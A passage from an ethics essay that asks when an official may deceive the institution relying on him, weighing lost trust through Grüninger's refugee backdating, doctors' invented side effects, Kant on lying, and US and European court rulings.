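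Some of the harm did deserve to count. A police commander's reports matter for ordinary crimes as well, and it would have been a loss if judges had stopped believing his officers about burglaries, though a small one compared with the life of even one refugee. The small Jewish community in St Gallen had to pay for the refugees' care, which was a heavy burden, and each person Grüninger let in added to it. Investigators questioned Sidney Dreifuss, who ran the aid organisation, about the backdating it had done on Grüninger's instructions. And once Grüninger lost his post, he could no longer let anyone in.

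Yad Vashem's *Justice for Captain Paul Grüninger* gives two reasons why the canton dismissed him before the investigation was over. Its government would not tolerate its highest police officer breaking its principles for public officials, and it wanted to avoid a public discussion of the conduct of Keel, a minister. The appeal to principle is weaker because Keel had worked with Grüninger and supported him. Grüninger mainly deceived the federal authorities in Bern.

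Grüninger's case also shows how a state can rely less on its officers. In September 1938, border officials had to judge whether a traveller with a German passport was a Jewish refugee. In October, the Swiss government approved an agreement under which Germany would stamp a J in the passports of Jews, and officials then only had to look for the letter. Grüninger did not cause this, since the government had been looking for such a method for months and had not yet investigated him. But a government that distrusts its officers has an extra reason to adopt methods like this, and they may do more harm than the officers' honest reports would have.

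Grüninger seems to have had no patience for this kind of weighing. In 1954 he said that human lives had been at stake and asked, "How could I then seriously consider bureaucratic schemes and calculations"? He reached the right answer without weighing the harms because the harm he prevented was so much greater than any he caused. His biographer, Stefan Keller, told the Los Angeles Times that after the 1995 verdict officials could no longer excuse themselves by saying they were following orders. That is a narrower claim than saying officials may deceive their superiors whenever they think an order is wrong.

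### Deceivers as judges of institutions

Grüninger was right about the border closure, but most people who deceive an authority for a good cause believe the authority is in the wrong. A Swiss officer who thought the closure too lenient could have postdated refugees' entries just as confidently, like the strict officer who postdates claims.

Doctors can make mistakes too, even about medicine. *Revealed Opportunism* (Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz, 2016) studied an Israeli health insurer that restricted a group of newer, expensive drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease. One way to qualify was to have had side effects, such as a cough, from ACE inhibitors, a cheaper group of drugs. The insurer dropped the restriction in stages as cheap versions of the newer drugs appeared, the last of them in 2011. Kahan and colleagues examined the records of 151,845 patients taking ACE inhibitors to see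 whether doctors reported side effects less often once they no longer needed such reports to prescribe the newer drugs.

Among patients new to the drugs, reports of side effects fell from 10 per 1,000 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2012. Among those who had taken them for at least a year, they fell from 5.4 per 1,000 in 2008 to 1.9 in 2012. The second fall is more suspicious because a cough rarely begins after the first year. Kahan and colleagues suspect that some doctors had invented side effects because they thought the expensive drugs worked better, although the evidence did not show this. If so, these doctors deceived the insurer for almost no benefit and used up money that could have treated other patients.

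The evidence is indirect, since nobody checked which patients really had coughs. Doctors may have stopped recording genuine ones once they no longer had a reason to. Even while the restriction was in force, reports were well below the rates other researchers had found, so doctors were clearly leaving out many real side effects.

Mistakes of this kind matter a great deal if a deceiver is allowed to count lost reliance as a benefit. Suppose an officer is certain that his office does more harm than good, and credits himself with 2,000 units for the distrust that discovery would cause. If only 30% of officers who feel this certain are right, the distrust is on average worth

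0.3 × 2,000 − 0.7 × 2,000 = −800 units.

An agent who wrongly concludes that an institution doesn't deserve to rely on him will count the loss of that reliance as a benefit when it is a harm, and will also misjudge its size. It is safer to count the loss as a benefit only when the institution's wrong is plain to people who don't share the agent's other opinions. Grüninger needed to know only that Switzerland was sending people back to violent persecution. A doctor who thinks an insurer's priorities are unjust has to know how well the treatment works and what the insurer would otherwise have done with the money.

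Innocent people may rely on the same records as the unjust institution. Kahan and colleagues warn that gaming makes medical records a poor source for research on how common a drug's side effects are. The harm falls on future patients, who have no part in the dispute between doctors and insurers. In the German transplant scandal, it fell on other people waiting for a liver. Even Grüninger's false entries could have misled a relative trying to find out when a refugee had reached Switzerland and whether he had left.

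### Deciding how much lost reliance should weigh

Someone judging a deception should therefore begin with what the institution would have done with a true report, which can differ from its general purpose. A police force protects people from crime, but in November 1938 an accurate report from St Gallen about a refugee's date of entry would have helped to expel him.

The deceiver should next find out who else uses the report. If others depend on it, he can sometimes protect them by limiting whom he misleads, as Tavaglione suggests doctors should by keeping their own records accurate. If he can't protect them, he should count the harm to them in full, because they have done nothing to lose their claim to an accurate record.

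It also matters whether the wrong is confined to one policy or runs through everything the institution does. Suppose that 95% of an office's decisions each do 0.3 units of good, and that the other 5%, which it makes under an unjust rule, each do 1.7 units of harm. The average decision is still worth +0.2. If general distrust cost the office 10,000 decisions in those proportions, the result would be

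500 × 1.7 − 9,500 × 0.3 = −2,000 units.

People harmed by the unjust rule would gain 850 units, and everyone else would lose 2,850. If the distrust prevented only the 500 unjust decisions, the gain would still be 850 and no one would lose anything. If every decision an office made were unjust, a deceiver would not need to worry about how far the distrust spread, unless the office replaced its officers' reports with something worse.

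Switzerland in 1938 was not wholly unjust, but Grüninger's deception concerned a policy that was unjust. The benefits officer can make a similar argument about the deadline, if it really is unjust to take a family's home over one day. But the 1,000 claims that arrive a day late each year are only 1% of the office's files, and the other families need managers who can believe what officers write. Even if managers distrusted only dates near the deadline, they would catch more of the late families the officer wanted to help.

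## Whether an institution's need to rely on its agents should decide the matter

Two people could agree that the benefits office deserves accurate dates and still disagree about what the officer should do. One might think an agent may never deceive an institution that needs to rely on him, however much good the deception would do. The other might allow deception only to prevent something terrible, or might weigh the office's need against the family's home, as in the sums so far.

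### Kant on lies and rights

In *On a Supposed Right to Lie* (1797), Immanuel Kant gave the best-known argument for never deceiving. He was answering the political writer Benjamin Constant, who thought we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Kant imagined a murderer asking whether his intended victim is in the house, and held that anyone who cannot avoid answering must tell the truth. He wrote that a lie always injures someone, "if not another individual, yet mankind generally", because it undermines the source of right, on which everyone's claims against each other depend.

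When Mill claimed that every untruth weakens people's trust, he was describing an effect that may be large or small and that other effects can outweigh, whereas Kant was describing something people need in order to have rights at all. A buyer gains a right from a contract only because the seller's declaration binds him. If people could lawfully make false declarations whenever they had a kind reason, no declaration would bind anybody. On this reading, a lie does the same injury whether or not anyone discovers it, and the officer could not count that injury as a number of units in his sum.

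*Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) reads Kant's essay as philosophy of law, not ethics, and calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically". It adds that the argument was not Kant's own, since Michaelis had presented it at Göttingen in 1750. The criticism seems fair in the murderer's case, since most people would lie to him and still make contracts with each other without difficulty.

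Kant's argument works better for official records. A family that files on time has a legal right to support, and in practice that right depends on the date in the file. If officers could write whatever date seemed kindest, families would depend on an officer's good will for support they have a right to demand. This is a good reason for an office not to let its officers choose the dates. But one backdated claim does not change the rights of families who filed on time. Only a widespread practice could turn those rights into favours, so the argument does not show that each false date does this harm.

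Kant also thought that liars are legally responsible for what follows from their lies, while people who tell the truth are responsible for nothing, whatever happens. Suppose someone tells the murderer that the victim has gone out, and the victim really has slipped out unnoticed. If the murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him, the liar is responsible for the death in Kant's view. By the same rule, the benefits officer would be answerable for any recheck and every mistaken imitator if he backdated the claim, but not for the lost home if he refused it. A court might want such a rule because it is easy to apply. It is much less suitable for deciding what to do, since the family loses its home whether or not anyone holds the officer responsible.

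Most Kantians have tried to avoid Kant's conclusion about the murderer, usually by denying that it follows from his principles. They could say, for example, that the duty to be truthful protects only people who are entitled to rely on what they hear. This repair is sensible, but it requires the agent to judge whether the authority is entitled to the truth, so reliance no longer decides every case.

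### What an agent gives up by taking the job

Another argument for never deceiving is based on the agent's agreement to do the job. The benefits office has its officers record dates so that it does not have to ask each of them whether the deadline is fair. An officer who takes the job and then writes dates to suit his own opinion of the deadline is using a power the office gave him for another purpose. Janice Lachance, who directed the US government's personnel office, took a similar view. Government Executive (1998) quotes her calling public service "a public trust" and saying that no federal employee has a right to lie.

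Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* discusses the same argument as it applies to employees who reveal secrets. On this view, people who agree to work for an organisation bind themselves to its rules and owe loyalty to it and to their colleagues. Kumar and Santoro also set out Rahul Sagar's objections to officials who leak. Sagar argues that nobody elected or appointed leakers to decide what the public should know, that leaks damage the loyalty a government needs, as any joint enterprise does, and that leakers seldom know why their superiors kept the secret or all the consequences of revealing it.

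Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone has to act on incomplete information, so Sagar's last objection would rule out every leak. The benefits officer can make the same reply. On authority, they reply that a leaker appeals to citizens by giving them evidence of wrongdoing and leaving them to judge it. The officer can't say this, because a false date gives nobody evidence and only moves the decision about the deadline from the managers to him. The argument from the agent's role is therefore stronger against deceiving an institution than against exposing it.

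Even so, roles do not seem to rule out every exception. Judges choose their profession and swear an oath, but according to Goldsworthy, legal philosophers agree that a judge might sometimes be justified in disobeying the law and lying about it. They mostly have in mind regimes such as Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa. Goldsworthy also describes Brand-Ballard's argument that a judge's role can count in favour of disobedience. The law may treat ordinary citizens unjustly but seldom requires them to treat others unjustly, whereas a judge who applies an unjust law has to inflict the injustice himself. The benefits officer is in a similar position, because he has to refuse the family himself.

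Anyone who thinks that an institution's need to rely on its agents is always decisive must also say what Paul Grüninger should have done. On Kant's view, he had to give the refugees' true dates of entry. On the argument from his role, he could also have resigned, but a successor willing to enforce the border closure would have sent the refugees back. A strict defender of honesty could accept that Grüninger should have let this happen, but it is very hard to believe that the federal authorities' need for accurate dates should have settled the matter.

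### Only to prevent something extreme

On a less strict view, the institution's need for honesty decides ordinary cases, but preventing an extreme injustice or a disaster can outweigh it. Goldsworthy's cautious rule for judges and Hooker's exception for disasters both take this form. In an ordinary case, the benefits officer would record the true date without having to estimate anything.

Goldsworthy argues for drawing the line at extreme injustice partly because people usually disagree less about extreme injustices than about moderate ones, so someone who acts only on the extreme ones is less likely to be mistaken. He admits that a severe injustice is not always an obvious one. Rival groups might also agree on such a line. Liberal and conservative judges, for example, could each prefer a system in which nobody departs from the law in ordinary cases to one in which both sides do so as often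 as they can. They would then pursue their disagreements through politics and regard a covert departure in an ordinary case as cheating.

He suggests that this may explain why most people think a strong enough reason can justify breaking a promise, even when nothing extreme is at stake, yet think judges must apply the law in all or almost all cases. The difference makes sense if a judge who departs from the law is likely to provoke other judges to do the same, since a private person who breaks a promise usually doesn't have that effect on others.

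It is hard to say where the threshold lies and why. Suppose the benefits officer may deceive the office only to prevent more than 500 units of harm. The loss of one home is 100 units, so he must refuse a family's late claim rather than backdate it, even if he knows that nobody will discover or copy the false date. Suppose next that a postal strike makes six families late, and all their claims reach him on the same morning. Together they stand to lose 600 units, so he may backdate all six claims, though he could not have backdated any of them alone. If the claims had gone to six different officers, each would have had to refuse, and all six families would have lost their homes.

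We could avoid this result by looking at what each person stands to lose. Death or persecution would then be bad enough to justify a deception, and the loss of a home would not, however many families were involved. But then an official would not be justified in making one false entry to save a thousand homes, which also seems wrong.

A more promising way to set the threshold is to ask how much harm an agent might do without expecting to. Suppose an officer can't honestly rule out a 10% chance of discovery, a recheck of the whole office costing 2,000 units, and one mistaken imitator who does 150 units of harm. With the immediate cost of 2 units, he should allow for

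2 + (0.1 × 2,000) + 150 = 352 units.

He should then deceive the office only to prevent more harm than that. Saving one home would not be enough, but saving a life would be if we count its loss as, say, 1,000 units.

This threshold is based on estimates about discovery and imitation, so it is a cautious way of weighing those harms. It would be higher in an office where discovery would do more damage, and someone who knew more about the office could justify moving it. Anyone who wants a threshold that does not depend on such estimates needs another reason for where to set it.

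Any threshold will also treat some nearly identical cases differently, as the office's own deadline does. That is probably tolerable in a rule that many people have to apply quickly. Agents would make a worse mistake if they stopped considering trust once their case passed the threshold. If an officer's lie would prevent 400 units of harm but was certain to cause 2,000 units by triggering a full recheck, he should not tell the lie.

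### The officer's whole sum

If reliance is one consideration among others, Grüninger's deception is easy to justify. It is also easy to see why a doctor should not invent a symptom to get a cosmetic nose operation paid for, since the patient gains too little to justify even a small loss of trust. Under this approach, small differences between cases do not abruptly change the judgment, and an institution that deserves less weight can be given less. But the person weighing the considerations needs figures that he usually does not have.

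The benefits officer's figures can now go into one sum. Suppose that discovery, which has a chance *p*, would lead to a recheck of the whole office, and that his example leads to one further falsification, which has a chance *m* of being mistaken. The total is

98 − 2,000*p* + (98 − 248*m*).

| Chance of discovery | 20% of imitators mistaken | 50% of imitators mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +126 | +52 |
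| 5% | +46 | −28 |

Neither change alone makes the lie disproportionate, but the two together do. An officer could easily be wrong about both, because he sees little of the auditors' work and has probably never thought about how well his colleagues would choose which claims to falsify.

The other assumptions matter as much. If discovery would do only 202 units of harm on average, because managers would probably recheck just this officer's files, the worst total in the table rises from −28 to +62. If the officer gives half weight to the harm his imitators do, it rises to about +10. If each falsification that colleagues know about prompts 0.8 more instead of 0.5, it falls to −106. A 1% chance of delaying the grace period would lower every total by another 29 units. Two careful officers considering the same family could therefore reach opposite answers without either making an arithmetic error.

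Their errors would not cancel out, either. Suppose the true total is −28, but one officer in ten is optimistic enough to estimate a positive total. Out of 1,000 officers with a late family, 100 will wrongly backdate the claim, each believing that he has weighed everything properly. The other 900, whose estimates were correct or too pessimistic, do not offset these mistakes. If the true total is +126, the pessimists will refuse families they should have helped. But an honest officer can discuss his refusal with a colleague, who may tell him he was too cautious, whereas an officer who backdates a claim has to hide it, so nobody can correct him.

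An agent can partly protect himself by checking whether the total stays positive on the worst figures he can't rule out. With a 10% chance of discovery and an imitator who is certain to be mistaken, the benefits officer's total is −252, so he fails this check. Grüninger would have passed it with almost any figures. The same calculation produced the threshold of 352 units, and the two approaches will usually agree when the agent knows little but differ when he knows a lot. For example, an officer with good evidence that discovery would lead to a recheck of only 100 files has a reason to lower his estimate, but a fixed threshold would not let him use that evidence.

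### Counting one loss twice

People who weigh a deception often list the harm it does and then add that it broke a rule. Suppose a critic accepts the total of +46 in the table, which already subtracts 100 units for the expected loss of trust. She then subtracts another 60 because the officer broke the rule that dates must be accurate, and gets −14. Whether she is right depends on the rule's purpose. If it exists only to let managers believe the dates, she has counted the same loss of trust twice, once as a consequence and again as a broken rule.

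To check, she could ask whether breaking the rule would still be wrong if it could not damage anyone's trust. She might think so because the officer promised to follow the rule, or because his lie was unfair to a family that was late and had an honest officer. She may count these reasons separately from any loss of trust, but she should then say how much the promise or the unfairness matters, instead of using a figure she chose for that loss.

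The same mistake is possible with a threshold. Suppose an official could prevent 400 units of harm by deceiving the benefits office, and expects the loss of trust to be 100 units. He subtracts the 100 and concludes that he must not deceive the office, because the remaining 300 is less than the threshold of 352. But that threshold already included 200 units for the danger of discovery, so he should have compared it with the full 400.

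Double counting can also favour the deceiver. If an officer values the family's home at 100 units and then adds something for his duty to prevent homelessness, he is counting the home twice, much as Tavaglione did with a doctor's duty to help patients.

### American courts on false answers

American federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a government agency about a matter within its jurisdiction. The leading case on whether someone who lied can object to the question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryson v. United States* (1969, *U.S. Reports 396*). In 1951 Bryson, a union officer, signed a statement denying any affiliation with the Communist Party. A 1947 law required all of a union's officers to sign such statements before the union could use the National Labor Relations Board, which deals with disputes between unions and employers. A jury convicted Bryson of lying about his affiliation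 but acquitted him of lying about being a member. He was sentenced to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and served almost two years before his parole.

In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a later law that made it a crime for Communists to hold union office. Bryson then argued that the earlier requirement had been unconstitutional too, so the government had no right to ask him the question. A district court agreed and set aside his conviction, but the Supreme Court held that the conviction stood whether or not the requirement was constitutional. It wrote that the legal system provides ways to challenge the government's right to ask questions, and that "lying is not one of them". A citizen may decline to answer or answer honestly.

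Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He thought the requirement was plainly unconstitutional, so Bryson's union had been entitled to the Board's help without any statement, and the lie had deprived the government of nothing. His argument resembles the view that an authority making an unjust demand has no reliance worth protecting. The majority wanted to protect official inquiries in general and did not need to decide whether this one was just.

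The majority assumes that the liar had an honest alternative. Bryson's alternatives were poor, because the Court had upheld the requirement about a year before he signed. He could still have refused to sign, but his union would then have lost access to the Board. James Knox, whose case the Court decided on the same day, was in a worse position. He had filed a tax form that understated how many people took bets for him. A truthful form would have incriminated him under Texas gambling laws, and filing no form was a federal crime. The Court would not let him challenge the requirement as a defence to the charge of lying, but it left open whether he could argue duress at his trial.

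The U.S. Supreme Court's *LaChance v. Erickson* (1998) applied the principle in *Bryson* to the government's own staff. Six federal employees had made false statements to people investigating their conduct at work, and their agencies punished them partly for these statements. An appeals board and a lower court held that the agencies could not punish an employee for falsely denying a charge. The lower court worried that employees who could not falsely deny a charge might confess to things they had not done, for fear of losing their jobs for lying. The Supreme Court rejected this worry and unanimously reversed the decision, finding no hint in the law of a right to "put the government to its proof" by a false denial. Employees may stay silent if an answer could lead to a criminal prosecution, though the agency may take their silence into account.

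In *Brogan v. U.S.* (1998), a union officer falsely answered "no" when federal agents asked whether he had received cash or gifts from a company whose workers his union represented. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction and refused to make an exception for someone who merely denies wrongdoing.

In all these cases, the courts refused to weigh what the liar hoped to achieve against the harm of the particular lie. That is close to the view that reliance always decides, but the cases are a poor test of that view because none of the liars was trying to save a stranger from serious harm. Most were protecting themselves, and Bryson was at best also helping his union. The right to stay silent also protects the person answering, and would not help a family that needs the benefits officer to record its claim as on time. In *Bryson* the Court said that its rule did not depend on how blameworthy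 the liar was, beyond what the jury had found, so a conviction under that rule does not show that a lie was disproportionate.

### European courts on disclosure

The European Court of Human Rights has weighed an institution's reliance on its agents against other interests, but in cases where employees broke a duty of confidence by revealing true information, not where they deceived anyone. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that people often think whistleblowing needs a justification, which suggests that they see it as a wrong. Whistleblowing resembles deception in that an employer relies on its staff to keep secrets as well as to report honestly.

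Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the Moldovan prosecutor general's office, was dismissed for giving a newspaper two letters, one of which showed a senior politician intervening on behalf of police officers accused of ill-treating detainees. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that his disclosure could damage public confidence in the prosecutors' independence, which it thought worth protecting. But it held that the public's interest in knowing about improper pressure on prosecutors was more important, and that his dismissal had violated his freedom of expression.

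The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) lists six questions that the Court has asked since *Guja*:

- Did the employee have another way to raise the matter?
- How much did the public interest require the information?
- Was the information authentic?
- How much harm did the disclosure do to the employer?
- Did the employee act in good faith?
- How severe was the punishment?

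The Court expects employees to go to a superior first, unless the internal channel does not work, retaliation is likely, or the problem lies in the employer's basic activity. An employee who checked the information as carefully as possible can keep the Court's protection even if the information later turns out to be false. This is a sensible way to treat a person who had to decide without knowing everything, and someone judging a deception could also ask whether the agent's estimates were reasonable at the time.

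Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which obtained very favourable tax agreements there for multinational companies. A colleague had already given a journalist copies of 45,000 pages of confidential documents. After the first revelations, Halet gave the same journalist 16 more documents, 14 of them tax returns. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts eventually fined him €1,000. According to EU Law Analysis' *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), Luxembourg's Court of Appeal decided that the public interest in the documents did not outweigh the damage to PwC, and a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed. In February 2023 the European Court's Grand Chamber disagreed, holding that the public interest outweighed all the harm the disclosure had done and that the conviction was disproportionate.

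The harm to trust in this case was partly a prediction. Luxembourg's attorney-general had argued that PwC undoubtedly lost the confidence of current or potential clients, who could no longer be sure that it would keep their secrets. According to press reports that the European Court mentions, PwC had a difficult year, then increased its turnover and hired many more staff. This growth suggests that the damage did not last, though some clients may still have lost confidence.

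The Grand Chamber also thought the Luxembourg courts had counted too few harms, because they had considered only the harm to PwC. It added the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the harm to PwC's customers. A judge using this longer list would have to be careful not to count the same harm twice, since professional secrecy exists partly to protect customers. The breach is a separate harm only to the extent that it damages something other than the customers' interests, such as the public's confidence that professionals in general will keep secrets.

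According to the European Trade Union Confederation's case summary, *Halet v Luxembourg*, the Court also found that dismissal combined with a criminal conviction would deter Halet and other whistleblowers from speaking. It was counting a kind of precedent, the one set by the punishment. Someone judging the benefits officer could likewise ask what a severe penalty would deter, since it might discourage other officers from falsifying dates but also from admitting honest mistakes.

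*Halet* also shows that such harms are hard to weigh, even for judges with no stake in the result and all the evidence in front of them. The Grand Chamber reached a different conclusion from the two courts before it, more than ten years after the disclosure, and five of its 17 judges dissented.

European judges would not necessarily weigh a lie to an official as they weigh a breach of confidence, because authenticity is one of the six questions and a false date is not authentic. Kumar and Santoro also require that a whistleblower disclose nothing he knows to be false. But if the benefits officer's managers refused to listen to his complaints about the deadline, he could give a journalist accurate figures on how many families had lost their homes because of it. He could do this without falsifying any dates, though he would be breaking a confidence and a court might still decide against him.
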